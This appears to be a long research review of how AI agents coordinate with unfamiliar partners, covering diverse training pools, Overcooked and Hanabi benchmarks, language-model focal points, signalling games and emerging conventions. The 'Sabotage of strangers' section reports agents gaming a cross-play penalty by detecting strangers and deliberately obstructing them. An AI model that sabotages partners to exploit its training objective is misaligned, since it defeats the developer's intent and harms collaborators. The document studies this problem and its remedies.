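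The number of styles can matter a great deal. In a version of the cat-and-dog game where Alice has four actions, all ten separately trained agents found the best strategy for playing with strangers when there were four styles. With two, three, five or six styles, some pairings failed.

More variety isn't always better. In *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) generated the most behaviourally diverse pool in their Overcooked comparison, but agents trained with it did worse with new partners. None of the diversity measures they tried predicted success well. Pools from which the agent learned to infer its partners' intentions were more useful, which makes sense if many of the extra differences didn't affect how the agent should respond.

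### Sabotage of strangers

A more direct approach is to penalise compatibility. The developer trains partners to score well in self-play and badly with each other, for example by maximising the self-play score minus a multiple of the cross-play score. In the corridor, if the first pair keeps left, a second pair that also keeps left is penalised, so it learns to keep right. This looks like an efficient way to collect different conventions.

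But agents can also lower the cross-play score by refusing to cooperate with strangers. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes handshakes, in which agents use an early move or some other clue to tell whether they are with their usual partner. With a stranger, they can play badly on purpose and collect the reward for being different. A developer who measures only the two scores can't distinguish this from a real clash of conventions.

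One remedy is to prevent an agent from telling whether it is in self-play or cross-play. A method called ADVERSITY does this in Hanabi by finding hidden situations from ordinary self-play that would have produced the observations the agent receives in cross-play. This fails in games where unfamiliar partners bring about situations that could never arise in self-play. CoMeDi, the method proposed in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, instead tries to make the situations agents face in self-play and cross-play more alike.

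Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, found that CoMeDi's agents still sabotaged unfamiliar partners in the smallest Overcooked kitchen by standing in front of the plate dispenser so that their partner couldn't serve any soup. Agents trained with a plain cross-play penalty did the same.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
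|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Plain cross-play penalty | 240 | 1.25 |
| Cross-play penalty with a rationality constraint | 240 | 240 |

Lauffer and colleagues' solution is the rationality constraint in the last row. An agent may make things difficult for others, but its policy must be a best response to at least one policy that a partner could have. Suppose each robot in the corridor can also block the passage, which loses each of them 1 point. An agent whose only goal is to make a left-keeping robot fail would block. The constraint rules this out, because blocking is never a best response to any partner. The agent must instead keep right, which is the best response to another robot that keeps right, and the left-keeping robot can learn from this opponent. In a game with this structure, training ends with the robot choosing each side half the time, which secures an average of 0.5 against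 any rational partner.

To enforce the constraint in larger games, Lauffer and colleagues give each agent a private training partner, called a manipulator. The agent's only objective is to score well with its manipulator, so it gains nothing from sabotage. The manipulator adjusts its play to steer the agent toward strategies that work with the manipulator but clash with those of the other agents. The researchers discard the manipulators after training.

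In a game that rewards two players for collecting coins of the same colour, this produced one agent that preferred green and another that preferred red. When paired, each first collected its own colour, but they then switched to a matching coin and earned part of the reward. In the small kitchen, the cross-play score of 240 means the method found no real conflict between strategies, so the near-zero scores of the other two methods came from sabotage.

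### Results in OvercookedV2

Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2 so that the cooks also have to communicate. Only one cook can see which recipe the customer wants, and both cooks can see only part of the kitchen. Six kitchens test three kinds of communication, each in a simple and a harder version:

- In the grounded kitchens, a cook can pay to press a button that displays the recipe.
- In the test-time kitchens there is no button, but both cooks find out whether each delivery was correct, so they can work out a code as they play.
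- In the demonstration kitchens they have neither, and the second cook must infer the recipe from the ingredients the first one puts in the pot.

Gessler and colleagues trained ten seeds of each method. These are the average cross-play scores. A negative score means that the penalties for wrong dishes outweighed the rewards.

| Kitchen | Self-play agents | Other-play agents | Fictitious Co-Play agents |
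|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, simple | −55 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded, ring | −12 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-time, simple | −81 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-time, wide | −30 | −11 | 23 |
| Demonstration, simple | 36 | 47 | 1 |
| Demonstration, wide | 40 | 62 | 13 |

Self-play agents scored between 145 and 194 with their own partners, and other-play agents scored between 121 and 175. Fictitious Co-Play had the best cross-play average in the first four kitchens and the worst in the last two, but scores varied so much between pairings that the smaller differences mean little. Self-play agents trained from a wider range of starting situations scored 112 in the simple demonstration kitchen, well above all three methods in the table.

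Fictitious Co-Play agents also scored only 22 to 95 with copies of themselves. Gessler and colleagues suggest that a copy is an unfamiliar partner for such an agent, because it trained only with the frozen pool. Two agents that have learned to follow may also have trouble when neither leads. If so, this would matter if developers all adopted this method, because their agents would meet each other rather than the simple partners in their pools. The researchers used a fairly small pool and think a larger one might help.

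### Varied environments and blocked states

Some newer methods vary the task instead of the partner, or vary both. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) train a single agent by ordinary self-play but give it a new environment in every game. In their simplest test, two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and must reach different green squares. Agents trained by self-play in a single environment learn a fixed rule such as "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails when the partner has learned the reverse. Fictitious Co-Play agents cope better with new partners but fail when the squares move.

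The researchers trained an agent on random starting positions and goals, leaving out the original grid. It scored 0.931 with new partners on that grid, where a perfect agent that always adapted to its partner would have scored 0.955.

They then built a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable Overcooked kitchens. In a study with people, agents trained on these kitchens outscored agents trained with a pool of partners, and people rated them above all the alternatives. Because the layout keeps changing, an agent can't rely on a particular pot or corner, and it encounters many more situations. But both agents always see the same kitchen, so they can still settle on a convention that works in every kitchen, such as always circling clockwise. Other-play would prevent this. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combines varied partners with varied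 environments, changing the environment both while building the pool of partners and while training the agent that will work with them.

A developer who can't change the environment can get a similar effect by changing only the partners' rewards, as Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) do in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*. They pick certain states of the game and penalise the partners for coming near them. A partner whose usual route is penalised learns another way to finish the task, and different blocked states lead to different habits. The main agent trains with these partners, and with copies of itself, under the normal rewards. Blocking an essential state, such as the one where a cook picks up a plate, would produce useless partners, so the software estimates how much value is lost to each block and gradually chooses the most harmful ones less often.

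They tested this in a game where four agents start in the middle of a grid and must each reach a different one of four goals. There are 24 ways to assign the goals, all equally good.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Standard self-play | 990 | 77 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 960 | 128 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 987 | 236 |
| State blocking | 982 | 957 |

The difference is very large, but the comparison slightly favours the new method. Kang and colleagues tuned its settings for each environment but used the published code for the other methods. They also added random actions and a task of predicting what the partner would do. The cross-play scores come from pairing agents trained by the same method with different seeds.

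### Working out the partner's type during play

A large pool can also make the second stage harder. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* that a best response to many partners often becomes a compromise that works tolerably with all of them without adapting to any, because such a policy is easier to learn.

They demonstrate this with a 16-round game. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and takes one of four actions. Bob sees her action and either guesses the number, earning 1 if he is right and losing 1 if he is wrong, or declines to guess and earns 0. He then learns the true number. Each Alice has her own code, which is one of the 24 ways to match each number to a different action.

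If all the codes are equally likely, a Bob who ignores earlier rounds would guess right a quarter of the time and lose 0.5 points per round on average, so he should always decline. A Bob who declines until he has seen what an action means, and then relies on it, would average about 12 points over the 16 rounds. In the experiment, an agent trained as a best response to the pool kept up with the researchers' adaptive method when the pool was small but fell behind as the pool grew.

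The adaptive method sorts the partners into groups and trains a specialist for each group. It measures the similarity of two pairs, A and B, by how well they play when they swap partners:

s(A, B) = [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)] / [J(A₁, A₂) + J(B₁, B₂)]

A value of 1 means that swapping partners does not reduce performance, and a value near 0 means the pairs are incompatible. During a game with a stranger, a network estimates what the partner is trying to do, such as fetch an onion, and the agent uses the specialist for the group whose behaviour fits best. In Overcooked, this also outperformed a single best response, and its advantage grew with the size of the pool. The method still depends on the stranger resembling one of the groups and on the agent having enough time to find out which.

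### Seeds, algorithms and people

Researchers test agents with three kinds of unfamiliar partner: agents trained with the same method but a different random seed, agents trained with other methods, and people. The agents' rankings can change completely from one kind of partner to another.

Lucas and Allen made the most extensive comparison of the first two. They collected 128 Hanabi agents from nine training methods and had every pairing play 2,500 games. The table's last column gives average scores with agents from three older methods that weren't designed for play with strangers.

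| Training method | Own partner | Other seeds | Other methods | Older methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary task alone | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| Auxiliary task and other-play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| Auxiliary task and Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |

Off-belief learning was perfectly consistent between seeds but scored the lowest of the nine methods with agents from other methods. Other-play helped between seeds but made no difference with agents from other methods. Any-Play did best in the last two columns, although an average of 14.2 is still far below what any of these agents scored with its own partner.

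When agents trained by different methods are paired, their scores depend heavily on which methods the researchers include. Most agents in this collection came from the same family of methods, and many used a technique that off-belief learning leaves out. Off-belief learning might therefore have done better with different partners, as it did with Hu and colleagues' agent that imitates people.

Agents trained from different seeds can also work well together just because they were trained with the same settings. In an Overcooked kitchen where the cooks work in separate rooms, Lauffer and colleagues trained two sets of self-play agents that differed only in their entropy coefficient. Agents tended to work well with others from their own set but were completely incompatible with those from the other set. In the smallest kitchen, where self-play agents from different seeds usually work well together,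 the researchers searched for a rational partner that would make one of these agents fail. They found one that moved anticlockwise, while the agent's strategy relied on everyone moving clockwise, and the agent's score fell from 240 to 4.6.

Tests with people are expensive and hard to repeat. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) provides a standard substitute for human partners in Hanabi. The team trained programs to imitate people, using more than 147,000 games from the website hanab.live, then improved them by self-play with a penalty for straying too far from human habits. Researchers can't download these programs, which prevents developers from training on the test partners. They must register an experiment in advance and connect to a server, where their agent plays 1,000 games. A second, optional test measures how well an agent predicts the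 moves in human games it hasn't seen.

The organisers released 3,079 human games for training, in which teams averaged about 23 points. They also tested the language model DeepSeek-R1, off-belief learning, and an agent trained with a model that imitates people, and they ran the first test of Fictitious Co-Play in Hanabi. They concluded that current methods still have great difficulty producing agents that play well with people when each player sees only part of the game.

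All the human games follow the H-group conventions, a large collection of techniques that players on the site learn. An agent that has never seen these conventions is therefore at a disadvantage even if it plays sensibly. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that players combine different parts of the collection according to their skill, so it isn't a single strategy. The imitators also respond to the history of each game, so they can take account of a partner who uses another convention. But they don't learn from one game to the next, so only the new agent can make a lasting adjustment.

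## Language models from different developers at a first meeting

The agents described so far learned each game from scratch by trial and error, and words such as "red" and "cat" meant nothing to them. A large language model first learns from a vast amount of human writing and can then play a new game from a written description, without practice. It can use the names of the options, their order, and what people tend to think of first, all of which label-free methods such as other-play deliberately exclude. If two companies train their models on much the same writing, the models may end up with the same focal points without the companies ever agreeing on any.

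### Choosing the same answer

In the simplest test, two models answer the same question and succeed if their answers match. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models and 301 people 12 open questions, such as "name a city" and "name a colour". They asked for any valid answer, one that matched another player's, or one that differed from it. The table shows how often two answers agreed.

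| Instruction | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the other player | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the other player | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Different models matched each other more often than people did, though less often than copies of one model. They also adjusted their answers to the task. About 6 percent of the models' answers were 1 when any positive number would do, but 79 percent were 1 when the models had to match each other.

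In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions that depend more on local culture. The questions came from an experiment with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, published in 2010. The main comparison covers seven models with downloadable weights: three versions of Meta's Llama, two of Alibaba's Qwen, and OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B. They also tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three orders.

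They scored the answers with the coordination index, the probability that two answers drawn at random are the same. If mⱼ of n answers name option j, the index is

CI = Σⱼ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Multiplying the index by the number of options gives a normalised index, which averages 1 when players choose at random and equals the number of options when they all choose the same one. For example, if six of ten players choose one of five options and the other four all choose another, the index is 42/90, or about 0.47, and the normalised index is about 2.3.

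These are the normalised scores when the model was told to choose the same option as a partner. The cultural prompt told the model that it and its partner were both from the city in question and that it should choose what a person from there would like.

| Questions | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Amsterdam, cultural prompt | – | 2.59 | 2.80 |
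| Nottingham | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| Nottingham, cultural prompt | – | 2.66 | 2.31 |

Each model score in the table comes from a single family, and models agreed more within a family than across families. When Aharon and colleagues pooled the seven models, the models still did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Even the pooled scores probably overstate agreement between developers, because about a third of the random pairs would come from the same company if all seven models contributed equally.

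One Nottingham question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People who were trying to match mostly chose Florida. The models tended to choose the first option listed, often reasoning that another model would do the same. This doesn't produce a match when two players see the list in different orders, just as an agreement to pull lever 3 fails when two developers number the levers from opposite ends. Another question offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People favoured 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number in the list.

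With the cultural prompt, the pooled models matched or beat people in both cities. The gain assumes every model receives the same instruction, and a high index doesn't mean the models chose what people chose. When another prompt asked for the option most unlike the rest, the models almost always picked Ontario, the only one outside the United States, so they would have met each other but missed the people in Florida. Aharon and colleagues also mixed GPT-oss-120B's answers with people's answers to the Nottingham questions, which lowered the normalised index by 0.87 compared with people alone. The cultural prompt brought the model closer to people, reducing the drop to 0.49.

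### Agreeing on what a signal means

Many conventions require more than naming the same thing. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of agent on nine small games in which players have to settle on a code, take different roles or find the same option. A text agent reads the rules and chooses one action at a time. A code agent reads the rules once and writes a program for both roles, so the researchers can pair its half for one role with another agent's half for the other. Unlike agents trained by plain self-play, these agents were told in their instructions that their partners would come from independent sources and that the goal was to do well with them.

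In one version of the cat-and-dog game, Alice can take a certain 5 points by removing the barrier, or she can signal with the light, which earns 10 points if Bob reads it correctly and loses 10 if he doesn't. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and wrote in its reasoning that neither code was better than the other. It still chose "light on" for cat, describing this as the natural code because an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, described a light as a natural warning sign and guessed dog.

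Hayler and colleagues then put each model in the same position 100 times to estimate its policy. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the barrier about 75 percent of the time. Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking always turned on the light, whether they saw a cat or a dog, so the light gave Bob no information. A likely reason is that the model sees only one animal each time. Turning on the light may look like an obvious way to announce that animal, and the model may never check what it would have done for the other one. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the best policy for strangers, which is to remove the barrier as Alice and decline to guess from the light as Bob.

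Changes in wording altered the models' choices even though the payoffs stayed the same. When the signals were changed to a red light and a blue light, the GPT models removed the barrier more often. When the whole description was in German, Qwen3-14B more often ended the game immediately.

A model with a consistent idea of the natural code should be able to use it with a copy of itself. But when GPT-5.2 was told that its partner was a copy, it removed the barrier only about 5 percent of the time and otherwise turned on the light for both animals. Bob could then learn nothing from the light, so his best choice was to decline to guess, which earns 0.5 instead of the safe 5. The information about its partner had led GPT-5.2 to abandon the safe option without a working code to replace it. In the naming questions, Ballestero and colleagues found that the same information made almost no difference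 on average.

Text agents did much better in a game where players could work out a hint's meaning from the hint itself. Each card has a number and a letter, and one player shows a card from their own hand to indicate a target card in their partner's hand. Models from four developers gave the hint that a person would give in every simple case and in 94 percent of the hardest ones, and their overall success was similar to people's. The failures came from needlessly complicated reasoning. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed 1C to indicate the 1C in Grok 4.1 Fast's hand, but Grok sorted both hands alphabetically, matched the positions, and guessed 2A.

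### Programs and alphabetical order

Five models from different developers wrote the code agents: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2. Each wrote six programs per game. The table compares their average scores in four signalling games with the score that two players can secure without any code.

| Game | Both halves of one program | Separate programs, same model | Different models | Safe option |
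|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat-and-dog | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 | 5 |
| Ten rounds of signalling | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 | 50 |
| Tiny Hanabi, original | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 | 8 |
| Tiny Hanabi, symmetric | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 | 8 |

In cat-and-dog, separate programs by Gemini 3 Pro scored a perfect 10 with each other, and those by GPT-5.2 scored 9.54. With programs by other models, they averaged −1.63 and −3.03, respectively. Programs by each of these two models seem to have shared a convention that didn't work with other models' programs. The same-model scores rest on only three pairings per model, though, and two separate programs by Claude Opus 4.5 scored −7.50 on average, so not every model was consistent across its own programs.

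The symmetric version of Tiny Hanabi shows the opposite result. Each player privately receives card 1 or card 2. The first player chooses A, B or C, and the second player sees that choice before choosing. If both choose B, they get 8 whatever their cards are. They get 10 if the first player uses A and C to signal which card they hold and the second player reads the signal correctly. Using A for 1 and C for 2 works as well as the reverse, and they can get nothing if the signal fails.

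Label-free methods choose B because they have no reason to prefer either code. Nearly all the language models' programs paired A with 1 and C with 2, following alphabetical and numerical order. If a misread signal earns 0, signalling beats the safe option only when the probability that the partner shares the code is above 0.8. The programs matched often enough to justify the risk. They shared this convention even though their developers had agreed on nothing beyond the general instructions.

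Alphabetical order is a fragile basis for a convention, however, because it depends on the language. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but in German "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat). Two agents that read the same website in different languages could follow the same rule and end up with opposite codes.

Even within one language, an agent can order the options in several ways. Some programs in the cat-and-dog game put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so turning the light on meant cat. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so turning it on meant dog. In the ten-round game, Alice uses a square or a circle to tell Bob whether the correct lever is blue or red. Grok 4.1 Fast followed the order in which the instructions listed the words, so the square meant blue. Gemini 3 Pro sorted the words alphabetically, so the circle meant blue. DeepSeek V3.2 used the square for "same lever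 as last time" and the circle for "the other lever". Grok's and Gemini's programs each scored 100 when paired with separate programs by the same model, but averaged 10 and −6, respectively, with programs by other models.

A familiar order can also distract from a better solution. In the original Tiny Hanabi, the payoffs favour using A for card 2 and C for card 1. Some programs followed the payoffs and others followed alphabetical order, and pairs of different models averaged less than the 8 they could have got by playing safe. Hayler and colleagues isolated this conflict in another game, where one lever pays the most, at 1.01, and another is marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the highest-paying lever, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs. Either lever could serve as a focal point, but both players need to choose the same one.

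### Why the results differ by task

Aharon and colleagues describe the models' ability to coordinate as remarkable, while Hayler and colleagues conclude that models fail even in simple games. Much of this difference comes from the tasks. In a naming question, models rarely agree by chance, a mismatch carries no penalty, and there is no safe alternative. Any shared tendency therefore helps, and agreeing half the time is a good result.

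In the cat-and-dog game, signalling beats the safe option, worth 5, only if Bob shares Alice's code with a probability above 0.75. If two models shared a code 53 percent of the time, the rate at which Ballestero and colleagues' different models matched, they would average 0.6 by signalling. Even the 72 percent rate for copies would give only 4.4. Agreement about cities and colours doesn't directly predict agreement about codes, but the comparison shows that the same rate of agreement can look impressive in one study and be too low in another.

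The number of plausible cues also matters. A question about positive numbers has one especially prominent answer. A code links two sets of words, and the link can follow the alphabet, the order of the list, binary numbers or everyday associations. The models agreed on A for 1 and C for 2 because most of these cues point to the same answer there, but the cues conflict for cats, dogs and lights.

### Taking different roles

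Similarity becomes a problem when two players must do different things. Ballestero and colleagues found that copies of the same model gave the same answer 27 percent of the time when they were supposed to differ, compared with 9 percent for different models. The copies had other valid answers available. When the researchers had each model list up to 100 of them and pick one at random, copies agreed only 12 percent of the time.

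Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, paired each of 13 models with a copy of itself in single-round games and told it that its partner was the same model. A score of 1 is the best joint result, 0 is what a standard equilibrium without coordination would earn, and −1 is the worst joint result. Several small open-weight models did well when the players had to match but scored below −0.5 when they had to choose different actions. In chicken, a contest much like the one over the free slot, most of the open-weight models scored close to 0. The two strongest models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did well in nearly every two-player game. The study didn't pair models from different developers.

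Hayler and colleagues did so in a game about right of way, in which two players have to swap ends of a tunnel whose middle has room for only one. They based the game on a video of two Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each hesitating to let the other go first. GPT-5.2 wrote a program in which the player heading right goes first, while Claude Opus 4.5 wrote one in which that player waits. If the two programs are paired, both players try to enter or both wait, depending on which program starts at which end. The two booking agents in the opening example fail in the same way, except that their rules depend on order of arrival instead of direction of travel.

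### The Bargaining Table

The Bargaining Table adds a conflict of interest. Two players, blue and orange, each have a home square on a nine-by-nine board, and several discs of different values are scattered across the board. Without talking, each player assigns every disc to one of the two players. If they agree on a disc, the player they chose receives its value. If they disagree, both lose 20 percent of its value.

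Each disc is a small version of the contest over the free slot. Each player would rather have it, but both lose if both claim it or if each tries to give it to the other. A board with k discs therefore has 2ᵏ pure equilibria, one for each way of dividing them. The payoffs don't favour any division, but a natural choice, given the board, is to give each disc to the player whose square is nearer.

Aharon and colleagues scored GPT-oss against the choices university students made in an earlier study. The table shows average payoffs when different players took the blue side.

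| Blue player | Blue's payoff | Payoff of the people playing orange |
|---|---|---|
| People | 23.8 | 27.6 |
| Rule: each disc goes to the nearer player | 31.7 | 33.9 |
| Rule: claim every disc | 37.5 | −11.1 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 28.5 | 18.8 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 28.5 | 32.0 |

GPT-oss-120B played much like the distance-based rule. It earned more than people did in the same position, and its opponents also did better. Claiming every disc earned the blue player even more, but only because the recorded opponents had left many discs to blue and couldn't change their choices. When both sides claimed every disc, each lost 20.8.

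The result suggests that a language model can adopt a division that suits people without being trained on the game. It doesn't show whether models from two developers would divide the discs the same way, because the model's partner was always a human or a fixed rule. The distance rule is at least easy to derive from the board, and unlike a rule based on the alphabet, it doesn't change with the language.

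### Shared written principles

If models read instructions, developers could agree on a few sentences of advice instead of a training method. Hayler and colleagues call such a text a coordination-friendly definition. Under their hand-written version, an agent should avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. It should ask whether a different signalling code would have worked just as well, and whether two similar players could have swapped roles. This is close to the idea behind other-play in plain English. It is also the kind of high-level idea that Treutlein and colleagues would let developers share, since it doesn't specify what any signal means.

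The researchers paired Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 in every combination, for five games of cat-and-dog each. Without the principles, the 16 combinations averaged about 3.3 points. With examples of good play from three other games, the average was about 4.3, although with so few games the difference could be chance. With the principles, every game ended with the safe 5.

The same caution can lower scores where a convention would have worked. In the ten-round game, players can learn each other's code from the results of earlier rounds. Text agents using Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 with copies of themselves, and those using GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With the principles, both averages fell to exactly 50 because Alice took the safe option in every round. Hayler and colleagues think this is better than relying on brittle conventions that sometimes fail badly, but they consider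 how to avoid both problems an open question.

For programs written by different models, the gains were less consistent.

| Game | Without the principles | With the principles | Safe option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat-and-dog | −0.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Ten rounds of signalling | 25.5 | 36.2 | 50 |
| Tiny Hanabi, symmetric | 9.5 | 7.1 | 8 |

In symmetric Tiny Hanabi, the principles discouraged the alphabetical code that nearly every program had shared. The average fell below the safe score because some programs still signalled while others had stopped. A principle that only some programs follow can therefore be worse than no principle. It is also unclear from the text whether agents should use a rule such as "whoever arrived first takes it". The reverse rule would work as well, which counts against using either, but agents would still need some rule to avoid a collision.

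Hayler and colleagues also had a model search for better principles by repeatedly editing the text. Their software kept the edits that improved scores between separately written programs in two games. The resulting sentence instructs agents to prefer actions that make sense under several plausible interpretations, and to avoid those that require the partner to guess one unstated reason. It improved Grok 4.1 Fast's play with itself more than the hand-written version did, and brought modest gains between different models. Neither version helped in a small form of Hanabi.

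### More reasoning and newer models

Reasoning at greater length before answering didn't improve GPT-oss-120B's coordination on Aharon and colleagues' questions, and sometimes made it worse. Its longer explanations often ended with an arbitrary choice, such as the first option. With the cultural prompt, it often chose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the English football league, over 2000. There is a good local reason for that choice, but a partner would have to think of the same reason to match it.

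In cat-and-dog, GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.2 with little reasoning to 0.9 with the most, because it more often convinced itself that its partner would share its code. Three newer models removed the barrier more often when they reasoned longer:

| Model playing Alice | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
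| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

These results make sense if reasoning mainly helps agents work out what follows from the rules. An agent can tell from the payoffs that removing the barrier is the better choice with a stranger, but it can't calculate whether "light on" means cat, and thinking longer may only give it better arguments for one arbitrary answer. Ballestero and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since reasoning models were better than other models at giving different answers but no better at giving the same one.

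Greater general ability doesn't guarantee the safe choice either. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the barrier far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Google's models changed in the other direction. Gemini 3 Pro consistently signalled with the light, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored exactly 5 in all 20 of its games as Alice, which is possible only if it removed the barrier every time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released stronger models since these tests, and neighbouring versions differ enough that the older results may not apply to the new models. An agent that has learned to work with one version of a partner's model may also have to relearn after an update.

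## Conventions formed by repeated contact between different models

The two booking agents in the opening example fail every time because neither changes its rule. If they met repeatedly and kept a record of what happened, one or both could change its rule. Whether a company's private convention lasted would then depend on which agents adapted to which.

In an early experiment, Graesser, Cho and Kiela (2019, *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games*) trained groups of neural networks from scratch on a game in which two players each see half a picture, exchange messages, and must both choose the right caption out of ten. Groups that trained separately developed different codes. The researchers then connected some agents across two groups of ten and continued the training. With enough cross-group practice, even agents that had never played each other succeeded about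 66 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. If one group was larger, its code took over almost unchanged, but if the groups were the same size, a new and simpler code replaced both.

Those agents adapted because training kept changing their networks. A language model's network usually stays fixed after release, but the model can change its choices in response to a record of past meetings in its prompt.

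### The naming game

In the naming game, agents meet in random pairs, and each picks a name for the same thing from a fixed list. They succeed if the names match. Each agent remembers its recent meetings and uses them to choose its next name. No agent sees the whole group and nothing rewards group-wide agreement, but groups usually drift towards a single name.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran the game with groups of 24 copies of one language model. Each name was one of ten letters, and each agent remembered its last five meetings. Both agents gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The prompt described a game between two players and didn't mention a group. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama, and groups of each model settled on one letter.

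The researchers also measured how Llama 3.1 chose between just two letters, Q and M. An agent kept its letter 99 percent of the time after a match and switched to its partner's letter 97 percent of the time after a mismatch. Two agents that start on different letters will therefore usually both switch and miss again. After two misses, their choices are less predictable. The measured probabilities imply that they would match on the third try about 53 percent of the time, and that about 87 percent of those matches would be on M.

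Agents with no history had chosen Q and M about equally often, so testing single agents would not have revealed this preference. The preference appears because the policy isn't symmetry-equivariant, meaning that swapping Q and M throughout an agent's history doesn't simply swap its choices. Flint Ashery and colleagues call the group's resulting tendency to favour one name collective bias.

Collective bias can differ between developers' models. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) simulated groups of agents choosing between "her" and "his", with every agent in a group using the same model. Groups using Alibaba's Qwen or Microsoft's Phi settled on "her", while those using OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's Llama settled on "his", although individual agents of all four models started with nearly the same preferences. Larger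 groups were more predictable, and above a certain size, nearly all groups of the same model that reached agreement chose the same word. Two companies could therefore have large, stable populations of agents with opposite conventions.

### The dispute over training data

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised two objections to the claim that these conventions emerge spontaneously. The first was that the software discarded an agent's other names after a match, which made repeating the successful name trivial. The second was that the models' training data probably included writing about such games. When they showed the game's description to 14 models, most identified it as a coordination game and recommended repeating a choice that had worked. The groups might therefore just be reproducing published results.

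Flint Ashery and colleagues argued in their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the update rule is a standard part of the naming game, and that recognising the game doesn't tell an agent which letter to choose. Every model they questioned also described the game as having a single opponent. If all the agents had stuck with their first successful letter, as the models recommended, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would have stayed divided. A memorised script also wouldn't explain collective bias, or why a group abandons an established letter when enough agents persist with another.

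A later experiment partly supports both sides. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve open-weight models, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. With five of them, when all the agents saw the list of names in the same order, they matched on the first name in each of the first 20 meetings. When each agent saw the list in its own random order, those groups took 75 to 129 meetings to agree, and they still settled on the same name. The agents evidently shared a preference for that name, but they needed to interact before they agreed. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the list from the start, so list order can't explain their results.

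The origin of an agent's habit of copying matters less when agents from different companies meet. An agent that copies its partner because its training data included writing about coordination games will also copy a partner from another company. The objection matters more in situations that don't resemble any published game, where the agent may not copy at all.

### Three models with three labels

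Each group in these experiments contained only one model. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed three models from the same family in each group. A group had 24 agents, with eight using a large model, eight a medium one and eight a small one. Each model had its own label, a meaningless five-letter string such as "fmhja". Each agent's memory began with 20 copies of its model's label, so the three models started in complete disagreement.

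In each interaction, the software picked a speaker and a listener at random. The speaker gave one of the three labels, and the listener added it to its memory and dropped the oldest entry. The prompt explained that the players were choosing a label for the same thing, but it didn't mention a reward or instruct them to agree.

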